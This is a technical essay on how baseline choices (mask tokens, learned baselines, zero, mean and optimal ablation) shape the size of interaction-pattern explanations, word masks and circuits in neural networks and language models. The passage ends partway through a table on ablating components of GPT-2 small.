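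A third kind of masking could show which graph is better. For example, one could replace the masked variables with random draws from the data, average the network's outputs, and see which graph predicts these averages better with the same number of patterns. But this test would favor the mean baseline if x₁ and x₂ were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the averages for this function would then be 2, 3.5, 3 and 5, the same as the outputs for the baseline of one half. A convincing result would therefore have to hold under several kinds of masking.

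Another option is a test that needs no fixed replacement value. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains networks to output a small set of features that is sufficient for the prediction. It distinguishes three meanings of "sufficient": the prediction must stay the same when the other features are set to fixed baseline values, when they are drawn from a conditional distribution, or when an adversarial attack chooses them within a given range. Using the third meaning, one could rank the variables by score under each baseline and count how many of the top ones must be kept for the prediction to withstand the attack. This would compare lists of variables rather than whole graphs, and the result would depend on the range, but the test would not depend on either baseline.

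The similarity measure from the adversarial training experiment is an easier check. If a learned baseline removes accidental fragments, the patterns of two networks trained from different starting weights should be more similar under one shared learned baseline than under the mean. If the count falls but the similarity doesn't rise, the smaller graph is more likely to result from the masking.

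## Pattern explanations of large language models with fixed mask tokens

The 2026 studies of patterns in large language models hide a word by replacing it with a fixed token instead of a learned baseline. Most of them shorten the explanation by allowing a second type of pattern.

Wang and colleagues, who studied distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), chose a mask token as the baseline partly because it is standard for text. They rejected zero, mean and blurred baselines because they add something to an input or leave something in it, but those objections mostly concern images. They claimed that a mask token adds nothing unfamiliar to a sentence, but reported no test of this.

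### What replaces a hidden word

The models that Wang and colleagues explain were trained without a token that meant "blank". The paper refers to a section for the tokens Wang and colleagues used instead, but that section doesn't list them.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the argument for mask tokens and lists the tokens used for 50 open models. Each model's mask token was its unknown-word token if it had a suitable one, and otherwise its padding token, which in many models also serves another purpose.

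| Models | Token used to hide a word | Its usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, InternLM2 | Unknown-word token | Text outside the vocabulary |
| Llama 3 | Reserved token | None |
| Most Qwen models, OLMo 2 | End-of-text token | End of a document |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Image padding token | Filler in image inputs |
| First-generation OLMo, OLMoE | Padding token | Making inputs the same length |
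| Llama-MoE v2 | End-of-turn token | End of a speaker's turn |

None of these tokens is meant to represent a missing word. The end-of-text token is an especially odd choice because it already has a meaning. If it replaces "green" in "He is a green hand", the input becomes one document that ends after "He is a" and another that begins with "hand". Padding and reserved tokens instead lack a meaning of their own. Training code normally makes a model ignore padding, so the model has probably had little training on it in the middle of a sentence. Such a token can still affect the output. In Kim and colleagues' film review, replacing a comma with a padding token lowered the probability by nearly nine points.

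The claim that masking adds no unfamiliar signal is therefore unsupported, and probably false, for models without a trained mask token. The patterns still describe how the output changes when the token replaces the words, but replacing the words isn't the same as the words being absent.

An unfamiliar mask token can also create patterns, because a model's reaction to the token can look like a complicated combination of words. Suppose the output drops by 1 as soon as any mask token appears, and further mask tokens make no difference. The output is then high only when every word is visible, so the drop counts as an AND pattern containing all n words. A real model's reaction will be less tidy.

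### Splitting the output into AND and OR

The method for shortening these explanations builds on Li and Zhang's OR patterns. It first runs the model on all 2^n masked samples, using the same mask token throughout. It then splits the output on each sample x_T, in which the words in T are visible, into two parts:

v_and(x_T) = ½ v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = ½ v(x_T) − γ_T

The number γ_T can take any value, since the two parts always add up to the original output. The effects of a set S are

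I_S^and = sum over all L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v_and(x_L)

I_S^or = − sum over all L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v_or(x_{N∖L})

The AND effect is the Harsanyi dividend of the AND part, and it applies when all the words in S are visible. The OR effect applies when at least one of them is. Adding the effects that apply to v(x_∅) gives the model's exact output on every masked sample, whatever the values of γ_T. The method therefore chooses the values that minimise the total size of the effects:

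minimise over all γ_T: Σ_S ( |I_S^and| + |I_S^or| )

For example, a review might contain the words "terrible", "awful" and "dreadful", any one of which is enough to lower the output from 0 to −1. An explanation that uses only AND patterns gives each word an effect of −1, each pair an effect of +1 to correct for double counting, and the three words together an effect of −1.

| Split | AND patterns | OR patterns | Total size of effects |
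|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the AND part | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Half in each part | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Everything in the OR part | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Minimising the total gives the last row, which has a single OR pattern with an effect of −1. The mask token and the model's outputs are the same in all three rows.

Qin and colleagues prove that an OR pattern is an AND pattern with the masking reversed. If we treat the mask tokens as the input and the original words as the baseline, the dividend of S is the OR effect with its sign flipped. The split therefore amounts to using two baselines. AND patterns describe the effect of restoring words to a fully masked sentence, and OR patterns describe the effect of masking words in the full sentence.

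Minimising the total size of the AND and OR effects doesn't correct a bad baseline. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), a zero baseline gives one pattern. With a baseline of one half, the output is 0.25 when both inputs are masked, 0.5 when only one is masked, and 1 when neither is. AND patterns alone describe these outputs with three effects of 0.25. An OR effect of 0.25 and an AND effect of 0.5 for the pair describe them with two patterns. The total size is 0.75 either way, so the minimisation can return either list, and both are longer than the list for the zero baseline.

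Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, allow a small tolerance, as Li and Zhang do. Before splitting each output, their method may adjust it by up to 1% of the difference between the outputs on the full and the fully masked prompt. The size of the tolerance depends on the baseline, because the baseline affects the fully masked output.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Running a model on every masked sample is practical only for short lists of words. Lou and colleagues use ten words per prompt, which takes 1,024 runs, but twenty words would take about a million. They say that if only K patterns matter, the sparse Möbius transform can find them with computation that grows as nK log n, where n is the number of words.

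SPEX (Spectral Explainer), which Kang, Butler and colleagues introduced in 2025, handles inputs with about a thousand variables. It relies on most effects being close to zero and chooses its masked samples so that an algorithm from error-correcting codes can identify the large effects. It needs tens of thousands of model runs. On long inputs, it reconstructed the outputs of language models on masked samples up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each variable separately.

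ProxySPEX, a 2025 follow-up by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many model runs. It relies on the observation that when a large group of words has a joint effect, smaller groups within it usually do too. It fits decision trees to the language model's outputs on masked samples and reads the important effects off the trees, which take far less compute to run than the language model. Its reconstructions were about 20% more faithful than those of methods that score variables separately.

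Both methods count something different from AND and OR patterns. They write the output as a sum of Fourier terms:

v(x_T) = sum over all S ⊆ N of F_S · (−1)^(|S ∩ T|)

F_S = (1/2^n) · sum over all T ⊆ N of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · v(x_T)

Each Fourier term adds F_S when an even number of the words in S are visible and subtracts it when the number is odd. An AND or OR pattern of k words becomes 2^k Fourier terms, so counts of Fourier terms are not comparable with counts of patterns, even for the same model and masked samples.

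The two ways of counting can also favour different baselines. The table shows this for x₁x₂ at (1, 1). The counts in both columns include the term for the empty set.

| Baseline | Outputs: none, x₁, x₂, both visible | Non-zero dividends | Non-zero Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (−1, −1) | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 4 | 1 |

The simplest baseline makes each factor zero when counting dividends, and reverses each factor's sign when counting Fourier terms. Exchanging the input and the baseline changes only the signs of some Fourier terms, so separate OR patterns are unnecessary when counting them. Using a different baseline value can still change the count, as the table shows.

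### How many patterns the 2026 studies found

Qin and colleagues plotted the outputs of several models on all masked samples and compared them with reconstructions from the strongest patterns. Reconstructions from the top 3% or 5% of patterns followed the outputs closely. The researchers call the error minimal but don't give a figure for it.

Even a small percentage of the possible patterns can be a long list. One of the questions asks which of four animals does not lay eggs, and its words and answer options make 13 variables. That gives 8,192 possible AND patterns and as many OR patterns, so 3% is about 490 patterns and 5% is about 820. Reproducing 8,192 outputs with 490 numbers is a real reduction, but 490 patterns are still too many to read comfortably.

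Lou and colleagues report 50 to 150 patterns per prompt, which is about 2% to 7% of the 2,048 AND and OR patterns possible with ten selected words. These counts cover only the selected words. The rest of the prompt stays visible in every masked sample, so any pattern that includes other words is counted as part of a smaller pattern without them.

Many of the patterns may be of little use in explaining the prediction. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models predicting the same next word from the same prompt, using 16 models and 20 prompts from each of two datasets. In each pair, a model shared 2 to 22 patterns with the other and had 58 to 78 that the other lacked. The shared patterns were stronger and usually involved fewer words than the unshared ones. Among the more advanced models, the shared patterns accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction by the study's measure. The positive and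 negative effects of the unshared patterns largely cancelled out.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* found the same kind of patterns in language models during supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). Most of the patterns that disappeared did so within about 1,000 training steps. These mostly involved many words, cancelled each other out and almost never appeared in a second model. Continued fine-tuning added many similar ones.

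Both studies treat these large, cancelling patterns as noise in the model. I suspect that some of them are instead reactions to the baseline, since disruption by mask tokens would also appear as patterns of many words. Models could react differently to the same kind of token, which would explain why they don't share these patterns. Neither study distinguishes between the two explanations.

The same doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' finding that distillation makes patterns sparser. They also add a training penalty that pushes the effects of large patterns towards zero. To limit the computation, they divide a prompt's words into at most three groups and mask whole groups at a time. For one small GPT-2 model, the penalty lowered the entropy of the large patterns from 3.48 to 2.97, and it improved answer quality in most of their tests.

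The better answers suggest that the penalty does something useful. But calculating it requires outputs on masked prompts, so the small model trains on mask tokens that it would not otherwise see. Some of the drop in entropy could come from the model learning to ignore these tokens. Measuring the entropy with a mask token that wasn't used in training would help to test this.

### When sparsity is guaranteed

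Ren, Gao and colleagues' proof that a network has few AND patterns rests on the three conditions listed earlier. *Reconciling Contradictory Views* states them precisely, using ū(k), the average of v(x_S) − v(x_∅) over all masked samples with k visible variables:

- No pattern has more than M variables, for some limit M.
- The average output rises or stays level as more variables become visible: ū(k′) ≤ ū(k) whenever k′ ≤ k.
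- The average output doesn't fall too sharply under masking: ū(k′) ≥ (k′/k)^p · ū(k) whenever k′ ≤ k, for some constant p > 0.

All three depend on the baseline. An example is the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the point (1, 1), where its output is 1 whichever baseline is used.

| Baseline | ū(1) | ū(2) | Largest pattern | Rises steadily | Avoids a sharp fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 variables | Yes | No |
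| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 variable | Yes | Yes |
| (2, 2) | −1 | −2 | 1 variable | No | Yes |

With a baseline of zero, masking either variable removes the whole output, so no value of p satisfies the third condition. With a baseline of one half, the output falls in equal steps as variables are masked, so p = 1 satisfies the condition. With a baseline of 2, the output is 3 when both variables are masked, so it falls as the original values are restored.

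In a language model, the second condition requires the probability of the target word to rise, on average, as words replace mask tokens. That seems plausible for most prompts. But if a fully masked prompt made the target word likely, the condition could fail, and using a different mask token might fix this.

Both Lou and colleagues and *Reconciling Contradictory Views* test the proof's conclusion rather than its conditions. They sort the effects from 20 prompts per model by size and show that the curve drops quickly towards zero. This is good evidence of sparsity with the baseline they used, but it doesn't show whether another baseline would give the same result.

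The proof also covers only AND patterns. Qin and colleagues extend it to OR patterns by swapping input and baseline, which requires the conditions to hold for the OR part under reversed masking as well. Hiding a few words must then cause a reasonable share of the drop that hiding many words would cause. A pure OR pattern breaks this condition, because hiding one of its words changes nothing. Yet it is only one pattern, so the conditions are again sufficient but not necessary.

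### Would another mask token change the count?

In their main experiments, none of these studies changes a model's mask token and recounts the patterns. However, Qin and colleagues used different tokens for closely related models, so their results allow a few accidental comparisons.

The study measures how much a model's patterns change when the format of the prompt changes, for instance from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". The score averages the relative change in the salient patterns, and runs from 0 for no change to 2 when every effect disappears or reverses sign. Fine-tuned models usually scored lower than the corresponding base models. Among the 15 pairs, Qwen2-7B had the biggest difference, scoring 1.58 for the base model and 1.37 for the fine-tuned one. The two Qwen2-7B models also used different mask tokens, a padding token for the base model and the end-of-text token for the fine-tuned one.

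Larger models also tended to score lower. In the Qwen3 series, the score fell with every increase in size except the step from 4 to 8 billion parameters, where it rose from 1.484 to 1.499. The mask token also changes at that step, from end-of-text to image padding.

These comparisons are only suggestive. The two versions of Llama-3-8B differed nearly as much as those of Qwen2-7B, even though both Llama versions used the same token. A rise of 0.015 could easily be chance. But the study's comparisons between models would be easier to interpret if it had used the same token wherever the vocabulary allowed.

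In the format experiment, when a new format changed the model's answer, about half of the salient patterns reversed their sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most patterns changed considerably even when the answer stayed the same. The new formats changed only a few characters outside the question and its options, whereas a new mask token would replace about half of the selected words in a typical masked sample. I expect a new mask token to change the patterns at least as much, although their number could stay about the same.

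## Learned masks with learned replacements: how many words and graph edges can be dropped

One can learn a baseline while learning which words to hide, instead of choosing a token to replace them. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) do this with a method called DiffMask in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* They train a small masking model that uses a network's internal activations to predict whether each word should be kept or dropped. At the same time, they learn a single vector that replaces the embedding (the vector representing a word) of every dropped word. The network they are explaining doesn't change.

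The learned baselines for Shapley values and And-Or graphs had to work for many masked samples of each input. DiffMask tests only one masked sample per input, which keeps the chosen words and hides the rest. The explanation is the list of kept words, and its complexity is the length of that list.

### The fewest words within a tolerance

Each word has a gate z_i, which is 1 if the word stays and 0 if it goes. If x_i is the word's embedding and b is the learned baseline, the network receives

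x̂_i = z_i x_i + (1 − z_i) b

The objective is to keep as few words as possible across the dataset:

minimise over φ and b: Σ_x (number of words with z_i ≠ 0), subject to D(f(x), f(x̂)) ≤ m for every x

Here φ stands for the masking model's parameters, f for the network's output, D for a divergence between two outputs, and m for the tolerance. Gradient descent can't impose a strict limit, so De Cao and colleagues add λ(D − m) to the count. The weight λ rises while the outputs are too far apart and falls once they are within the tolerance.

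The number of words kept depends on the tolerance m. For sentiment classification, De Cao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a tolerance of 0.5. In a two-class problem, this tolerance would let a probability of 90% fall to 43%, which changes the predicted class. With a tolerance of 0.03, it could fall only to about 81%.

### Gates that gradient descent can train

A gate that is either 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. DiffMask therefore uses random gates from the Hard Concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, introduced for removing weights from networks during training. To sample a gate, one draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

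s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + a) / τ)

z = min(1, max(0, l + (r − l)s))

The masking model sets a, and a higher a makes the gate more likely to open. The constant τ controls how often the gate lands near 0 or 1. The second line stretches s to the range from l to r, where l is below 0, and then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so every value below 0 becomes exactly 0.

With l = −0.1, r = 1.1, τ = 0.5 and a = 0, the gate is exactly 0 in 23% of draws, exactly 1 in another 23%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest. Lowering a to −3 makes it 0 in 86% of draws. The probability that a gate is not 0 is sigmoid(a − τ ln(−l/r)), so the expected number of kept words changes smoothly with a and gradient descent can reduce it.

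Exact zeros matter because a partly open gate can still reveal the word. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses continuous masks with a zero baseline, so a mask value of 0.25 shrinks a word's embedding to a quarter of its length but leaves its direction unchanged, and a network may still recognise the word. De Cao and colleagues count any non-zero gate as a leak, and DiffMask scores each word by the probability that its gate is not zero.

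### Why one masking model serves all inputs

A learned baseline can carry information of its own. Suppose a network adds up a number for each word, and a review's three words have the numbers 3, −1 and 1, for an output of 3. If the baseline replaces each word's number with 1, the output is still 3 with all three words hidden, so the explanation is empty. The baseline can do this without copying the input, because it only needs to produce the same output.

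When De Cao and colleagues fitted the masks and the baseline to a single sentence, the method dropped every activation in whichever layer of the sentiment classifier they masked. Sharing one baseline across the dataset makes it harder to drop everything. If a second review has the numbers −2, −1 and 0, hiding all its words would require a baseline with a value of −1, but the first review requires a value of 1, and the same vector can't have both.

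Fitting masks to one input at a time causes a second problem, which De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence contains more of one digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s. When the answer is yes, a single 8 is enough to get the same answer from the network, so a search for the shortest explanation keeps only that 8. But the network is more than 99% accurate, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s.

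DiffMask trains one masking model on many inputs, a strategy called amortisation, so that the model decides what to mask from the network's activations instead of searching for whatever reproduces a known answer. In the digit task, it correctly divided the credit equally among the activations for the two digits in question. Its average divergence from the correct division was 0.00, compared with 0.27 for an exact search.

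The number of words the masking model drops also depends on which layer's activations it uses. With activations from the first layer of the digit network, it couldn't drop anything, because the digits that matter can't yet be identified from them. With activations from the next layer, it dropped everything except the two digits. In a 24-layer question-answering network, it took 13 to 16 layers to drop the name of a hotel unrelated to the question.

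In the upper layers of that network, DiffMask dropped more than 95% of the words and still nearly always preserved the prediction. However, the activations in those layers may already contain the answer, so the masking model could again choose words with hindsight. De Cao and colleagues raise this objection to another method that uses later layers. It seems to apply to DiffMask's own word masks too when the masking model uses the upper layers, which would make the shortest lists of remaining words the least trustworthy.

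### Dropping edges from graph networks

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) introduces GraphMask, which applies the same approach to graph networks. A node in such a network might be a word or a mention of a person. In every layer, nodes send messages along the edges to their neighbours, which add up or average the messages they receive.

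Deleting an edge removes a message that a node would normally receive, and this alone can disrupt the network's computation. Suppose a node usually adds up ten messages of about 1, and only two carry useful information about the input. Deleting the other eight reduces the total from about 10 to about 2, so the explanation would have to include them just to keep the total normal. GraphMask instead replaces each dropped message with a learned baseline, one vector per layer. With a baseline of 1, the total stays near 10 and the explanation needs only two edges.

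GraphMask's gates also use less information than DiffMask's. Each gate uses only the information available when the network computes the corresponding message, so it can't use the network's answer.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested this on a counting task like the one with digits, in which the network compares the numbers of edges of two colours. A correct explanation keeps all the edges of both colours and no others. Precision is the share of kept edges that have one of these colours, and recall is the share of edges in these colours that the method keeps.

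| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the fewest edges | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer, which fits a mask to each input | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each input | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, one masking model | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The shortest explanations here each reproduced the network's prediction and kept hardly any wrong edges, but they missed about five-sixths of the right ones. The two versions of GraphMask differ only in whether they use a shared masking model, so sharing accounts for the rise in recall from 26% to 100%.

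On real tasks, the share of items a network needed varied widely. The question answering task was to find an answer across several documents, and the role labelling task was to work out who did what to whom in a sentence.

| Network | What the method masks | Share kept | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Words | 53.7% | 37.9 | 38.3 |
| Sentiment, BERT | Activations | 32.4% | 37.9 | 38.9 |
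| Question answering, graph network | Edges | 27% | 59.0 | 58.6 |
| Role labelling, graph network only | Edges | 16% | 83.8 | 83.1 |
| Role labelling, with a sentence reader below the graph network | Edges | 4% | 87.1 | 86.6 |

These scores compare the predictions with the right answers (accuracy for question answering, F1 for the others), so they measure faithfulness only indirectly. The sentiment score went up after masking, so some predictions changed. GraphMask's shares are more convincing because it used a tolerance of 0.03.

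The kept edges also mattered. Dropping a random quarter of them lowered the question-answering score from 58.6 to 55.2 and the two role-labelling scores from 86.6 to 83.1 and from 83.1 to 74.4. This is a useful check because the objective measures only whether the kept items are enough.

*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a heart trace. Two parts of the trace often occur together in a heart attack, and keeping either one alone can preserve a classifier's prediction. If the classifier relies mainly on one of them, hiding that part changes the prediction, but hiding the other doesn't.

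Results from the question-answering network also support sharing one masking model across inputs. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted masks to each input separately, 91.0% of the kept edges were in the top layer and only 0.4% in the bottom one. But dropping the whole bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26 points, compared with 7 for the top layer. The shared model had 51.6% of its kept edges in the bottom layer, which fits these accuracy drops much better.

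### What a shared baseline can still hide

Sharing still leaves at least one way to pass on information. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that a masking model can encode the answer in its choice of what to keep. In one method they examined, one network is trained to pick a single pixel of a handwritten digit, and a second is trained to name the digit from that pixel. The second network was right 96% of the time. One pixel carries little information about a digit, but its position can work as a code, for instance with one position for each digit.

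Such codes are less likely with DiffMask and GraphMask because the network being explained is frozen and can't learn to decode them. But the masking model and the baseline are still trained together, and training could find combinations that happen to push the frozen network towards the right answer.

Suppose a network uses one word as a switch that determines which of two other words affects its output, and the learned baseline has the same effect as "on". The masking model can then drop the switch from every input where it is on, so half of the explanations might leave out a word on which the network always depends. Jethani and colleagues prove a related result for networks trained together with their masking model. The explanations of these networks leave out features that only determine which other features matter.

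GraphMask's baselines may themselves help keep accuracy up. After GraphMask had dropped every edge in all three layers of the question-answering network, accuracy was still 45.2%, but it was 33.1% when only the bottom layer's edges were dropped. If the second test deleted the messages instead of replacing them with baselines, the baselines may explain the difference. They could be keeping the totals normal, as intended, or supplying information that is useful for a typical question.

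Training a shared masking model with a fixed zero baseline would help separate these effects. De Cao and colleagues removed the sharing alone, and the sharing and the learned baseline together, but not the learned baseline alone. Another check would be to keep the chosen words or edges but use a different baseline, such as one from a second training run. If the same items no longer reproduced the output, the first baseline had been contributing to it.

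### Learned perturbations for time series

*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) compares learned baselines with zero baselines. Its motivating example is a series with regular spikes, where only the last, larger spike affects the prediction. Replacing an ordinary spike with an average flattens it, which can change the output and make the spike look important. Another ordinary spike would be a better replacement.

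Enguehard therefore trains a second network, NN, that reads the whole series and produces a baseline for every measurement at every time. The mask m takes values between 0 and 1, without Hard Concrete gates, and the objective is

minimise over m and NN: λ₁ Σ|m| + λ₂ Σ|NN(x)| + loss(f(x), f(m·x + (1 − m)·NN(x)))

This baseline can carry far more information than a single shared vector. Enguehard added the middle term to push the baseline towards zero and stop it from copying the series.

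The results depend heavily on this term. In a test on artificial data with known important features, reducing λ₂ from 1 to 0.1, with λ₁ at 1, lowered average recall from 0.75 to 0.08, while precision rose from 0.89 to 0.95. The weaker penalty produced much shorter explanations that left out nearly all the important features.

The comparison with zero used a network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of measurements. Enguehard removed the top-scoring 20% of the data and measured the cross-entropy between the new and original predictions, which is higher when the removed data mattered more. DynaMask, an earlier method, learns a mask but uses a fixed baseline, here each patient's own average.

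| Baseline while learning the mask | Test replaces data with averages | Test replaces data with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, DynaMask | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| Zero | 0.116 | 0.305 |
| Learned from past and future values | 0.118 | 0.318 |
| Learned from past values only | 0.122 | 0.344 |

The learned baselines did best even when the test used zeros, which should have favoured the zero baseline. But the zero baseline already achieved at least three-quarters of the improvement over DynaMask. Enguehard points out that the measurements were normalised, so zero is the average over all patients, and one can often infer the hidden value from a patient's own average. In a separate run, raising λ₂ from 1 to 10 also improved the result from 0.284 to 0.372, so the baseline worked better when it was more constrained. The test always removes 20% of the data, so it shows which features rank highest but not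 how many an explanation needs.

The advantage over DynaMask didn't carry over to a newer test. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to a forecasting network in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*. Their score is the change in the forecast after deleting the chosen inputs, minus the change after keeping only those inputs. Enguehard's method scored lower than DynaMask on all three datasets (0.29 against 0.31, 0.15 against 0.22, and 0.26 against 0.39). The test replaced deleted values with typical ones instead of the learned baseline. Inputs that are enough to preserve a prediction when the rest are replaced with a learned baseline may not be enough with a different baseline.

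Zheng and colleagues' own forecaster has built-in gates that are trained with the rest of the network. A closed gate means the values follow a learned seasonal pattern, such as the usual daily cycle, at the current level. The forecaster opened only 14% to 20% of its gates and scored between 0.85 and 0.95. On one dataset, replacing its on-off gates with partly open ones lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.62, because a little of every input got through.

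When Zheng and colleagues removed the seasonal pattern from the learned baseline, the share of open gates rose from 13.6% to 24.2%, and the forecasting error rose by 10%. The network then had to get the daily cycle from the inputs, so the explanation with the pattern is shorter partly because the baseline already contains the cycle. The level also comes from the whole input, including the parts behind closed gates. They acknowledge this and present the pattern and the level alongside the mask, which seems the right way to report an informative baseline.

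### Recent methods without a separately learned baseline

Other work from 2026, including the continuous text masks mentioned earlier, learns masks but keeps the baseline fixed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead uses a diffusion language model's own mask embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients. The model's training doesn't reward short explanations, so the embedding isn't trained to make a few words look sufficient. The paper describes the path from the mask to the word as a series of states the model was trained on. That is clearly true of the two ends, but less so of the blends between them.

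*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) learns masks for the parts of a language model instead of its input, multiplying the output of each attention head or neuron by 0 or 1. A zero baseline causes the same problem as deleting an edge in a graph network. If a head adds nearly the same vector for every input and later layers rely on that vector, the head has to stay in the explanation even though it barely responds to the text.

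## Optimal ablation: circuits in GPT-2 small with fewer edges

Using an attention head's average output as its baseline, instead of zero, would solve this problem. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead fits the replacement by gradient descent, so that it disturbs the network as little as possible. Li and Janson tested this on circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Unlike DiffMask and GraphMask, their method has no masking model that reads the input, so the circuit and the replacement values are the same for every prompt.

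### Testing a circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and one MLP block, which processes each word position separately. Li and Janson treat these 156 components, along with the input and the output, as nodes in a graph. An edge carries one node's output to a later node. The graph has 32,491 edges, partly because each attention head uses the earlier outputs in three separate ways.

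To test a circuit, they run the network with normal values on the circuit's edges and replacement values on all other edges. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting prediction and the network's normal one, averaged over many prompts.

The experiments used two tasks. In indirect object identification, the network completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the right answer is "John". In the Greater-Than task, it completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a number above 12.

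The size of a circuit depends on how strict the test is. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and found that eight components (single feed-forward units or attention channels) were enough to produce the same next word when all the others at the current position were set to zero. This test leaves earlier positions unchanged and requires only the top word to stay the same, whereas Li and Janson's loss compares the whole distribution over next words.

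Some researchers use a relative score instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as the circuit's score minus the score with everything ablated, divided by the same difference for the full network. The baseline therefore affects the scale as well as the circuit. If the full network scores 4 and the circuit scores 3, faithfulness is 0.75 when the fully ablated network scores 0, but only 0.5 when it scores 2.

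### Five kinds of ablation

| Ablation | Replacement for a component's output | Depends on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | No |
| Mean | Its average over the task's prompts | No |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | No |
| Counterfactual | Its output on an altered copy of the same prompt | Yes |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest loss | No |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measure how far a replacement is from neutral. On their scale, +1 is the component's normal output, −1 is its output on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. Replacing the true statement's output with zero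 puts it at −4 on the scale, so later layers receive a much stronger "false" signal than any false statement would give. The mean is usually close to neutral on average across pairs, but it can be far from neutral for a particular pair.

For counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson replaced the names in the indirect-object prompts with other random names. In the Greater-Than prompts, they changed the first year to end in 01, so that nearly any ending would fit. Everything else stayed the same, so the replacement activations are mostly consistent with the ones the circuit keeps.

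This only works if the two prompts line up word for word. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so most activations would be swapped with those of a different word. A counterfactual input also shares most of its words with the original prompt, so its activations can still carry useful information about that prompt.

### The best constant

Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation can raise the loss. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the network treat the prompt as a different one or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurs in normal use.

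The paper's example is a classifier with two possible inputs, one for each class, that relies entirely on one component. If the classifier lost the component's information and gave each class a probability of 50%, its loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead had the value for the other input, the classifier would give the wrong class a probability of 100%, and its loss would be infinite.

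Only deletion reflects what the component contributes, so they look for the constant that adds the least misleading information:

a* = argmin over a of E_X [ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the network's normal output on the prompt X, M(X, a) is its output when the component has the value a, and L is the loss.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant a*. Let g(a) be the average loss over all prompts when the replacement is a, so that a* minimizes g. If a replacement A is independent of the prompt, whether fixed or random, its expected loss is the average of g(A), which can't be below the minimum, g(a*). Zero, mean and resample ablation therefore all have a loss of at least g(a*). This proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, which can use a different replacement for each prompt.

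The same argument works for many components at once if a stands for a list of constants. If a circuit stays within a given loss under zero, mean or resample ablation, it also does with the best constants, so the smallest circuit within that loss under optimal ablation has no more edges than the smallest under the other methods. This isn't guaranteed in Li and Janson's circuit experiments, because they use one constant per component for all word positions, while their mean ablation uses a separate average for each position. Gradient descent may also miss the best constants.

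Suppose a component outputs +1 for half of the prompts and −1 for the other half, and later layers only square this value, so the network always outputs 1. The component's mean output is zero, so both mean and zero ablation change the network's output to 0, a squared error of 1 on every prompt. This makes the component look important, even though the network's output is the same whether the component outputs +1 or −1. Replacing the component's output with the constant +1 gives zero error, so a circuit can leave the component out.

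Resample ablation would also give the right answer here, because +1 and −1 have the same square. It does worse when a replacement value can be inconsistent with another component's value. If a second component always has the same value as the first, and later layers multiply the two, the output is again always 1. Resampling the first component makes the product −1 half the time, for an average squared error of 2. Replacing it with a constant a gives an average squared error of a² + 1, which has a minimum of 1 at a = 0. At least half of the loss from resampling is therefore due to misleading information.

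Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the loss is the squared error and the output is a linear function of the component's value, with a slope that is independent of that value. The layers of a language model are far from linear, so a different constant may do better.

Another way to make a baseline neutral is to train the network with dropout, which sets random components to zero. Zero would then mean "absent", much as a trained mask token does. But this changes the network, and Li and Janson expect it to spread the same computation over more components, which would make circuits larger.

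### Ablating one component at a time

Li and Janson first ablated each attention head and MLP block separately on the indirect-object task.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
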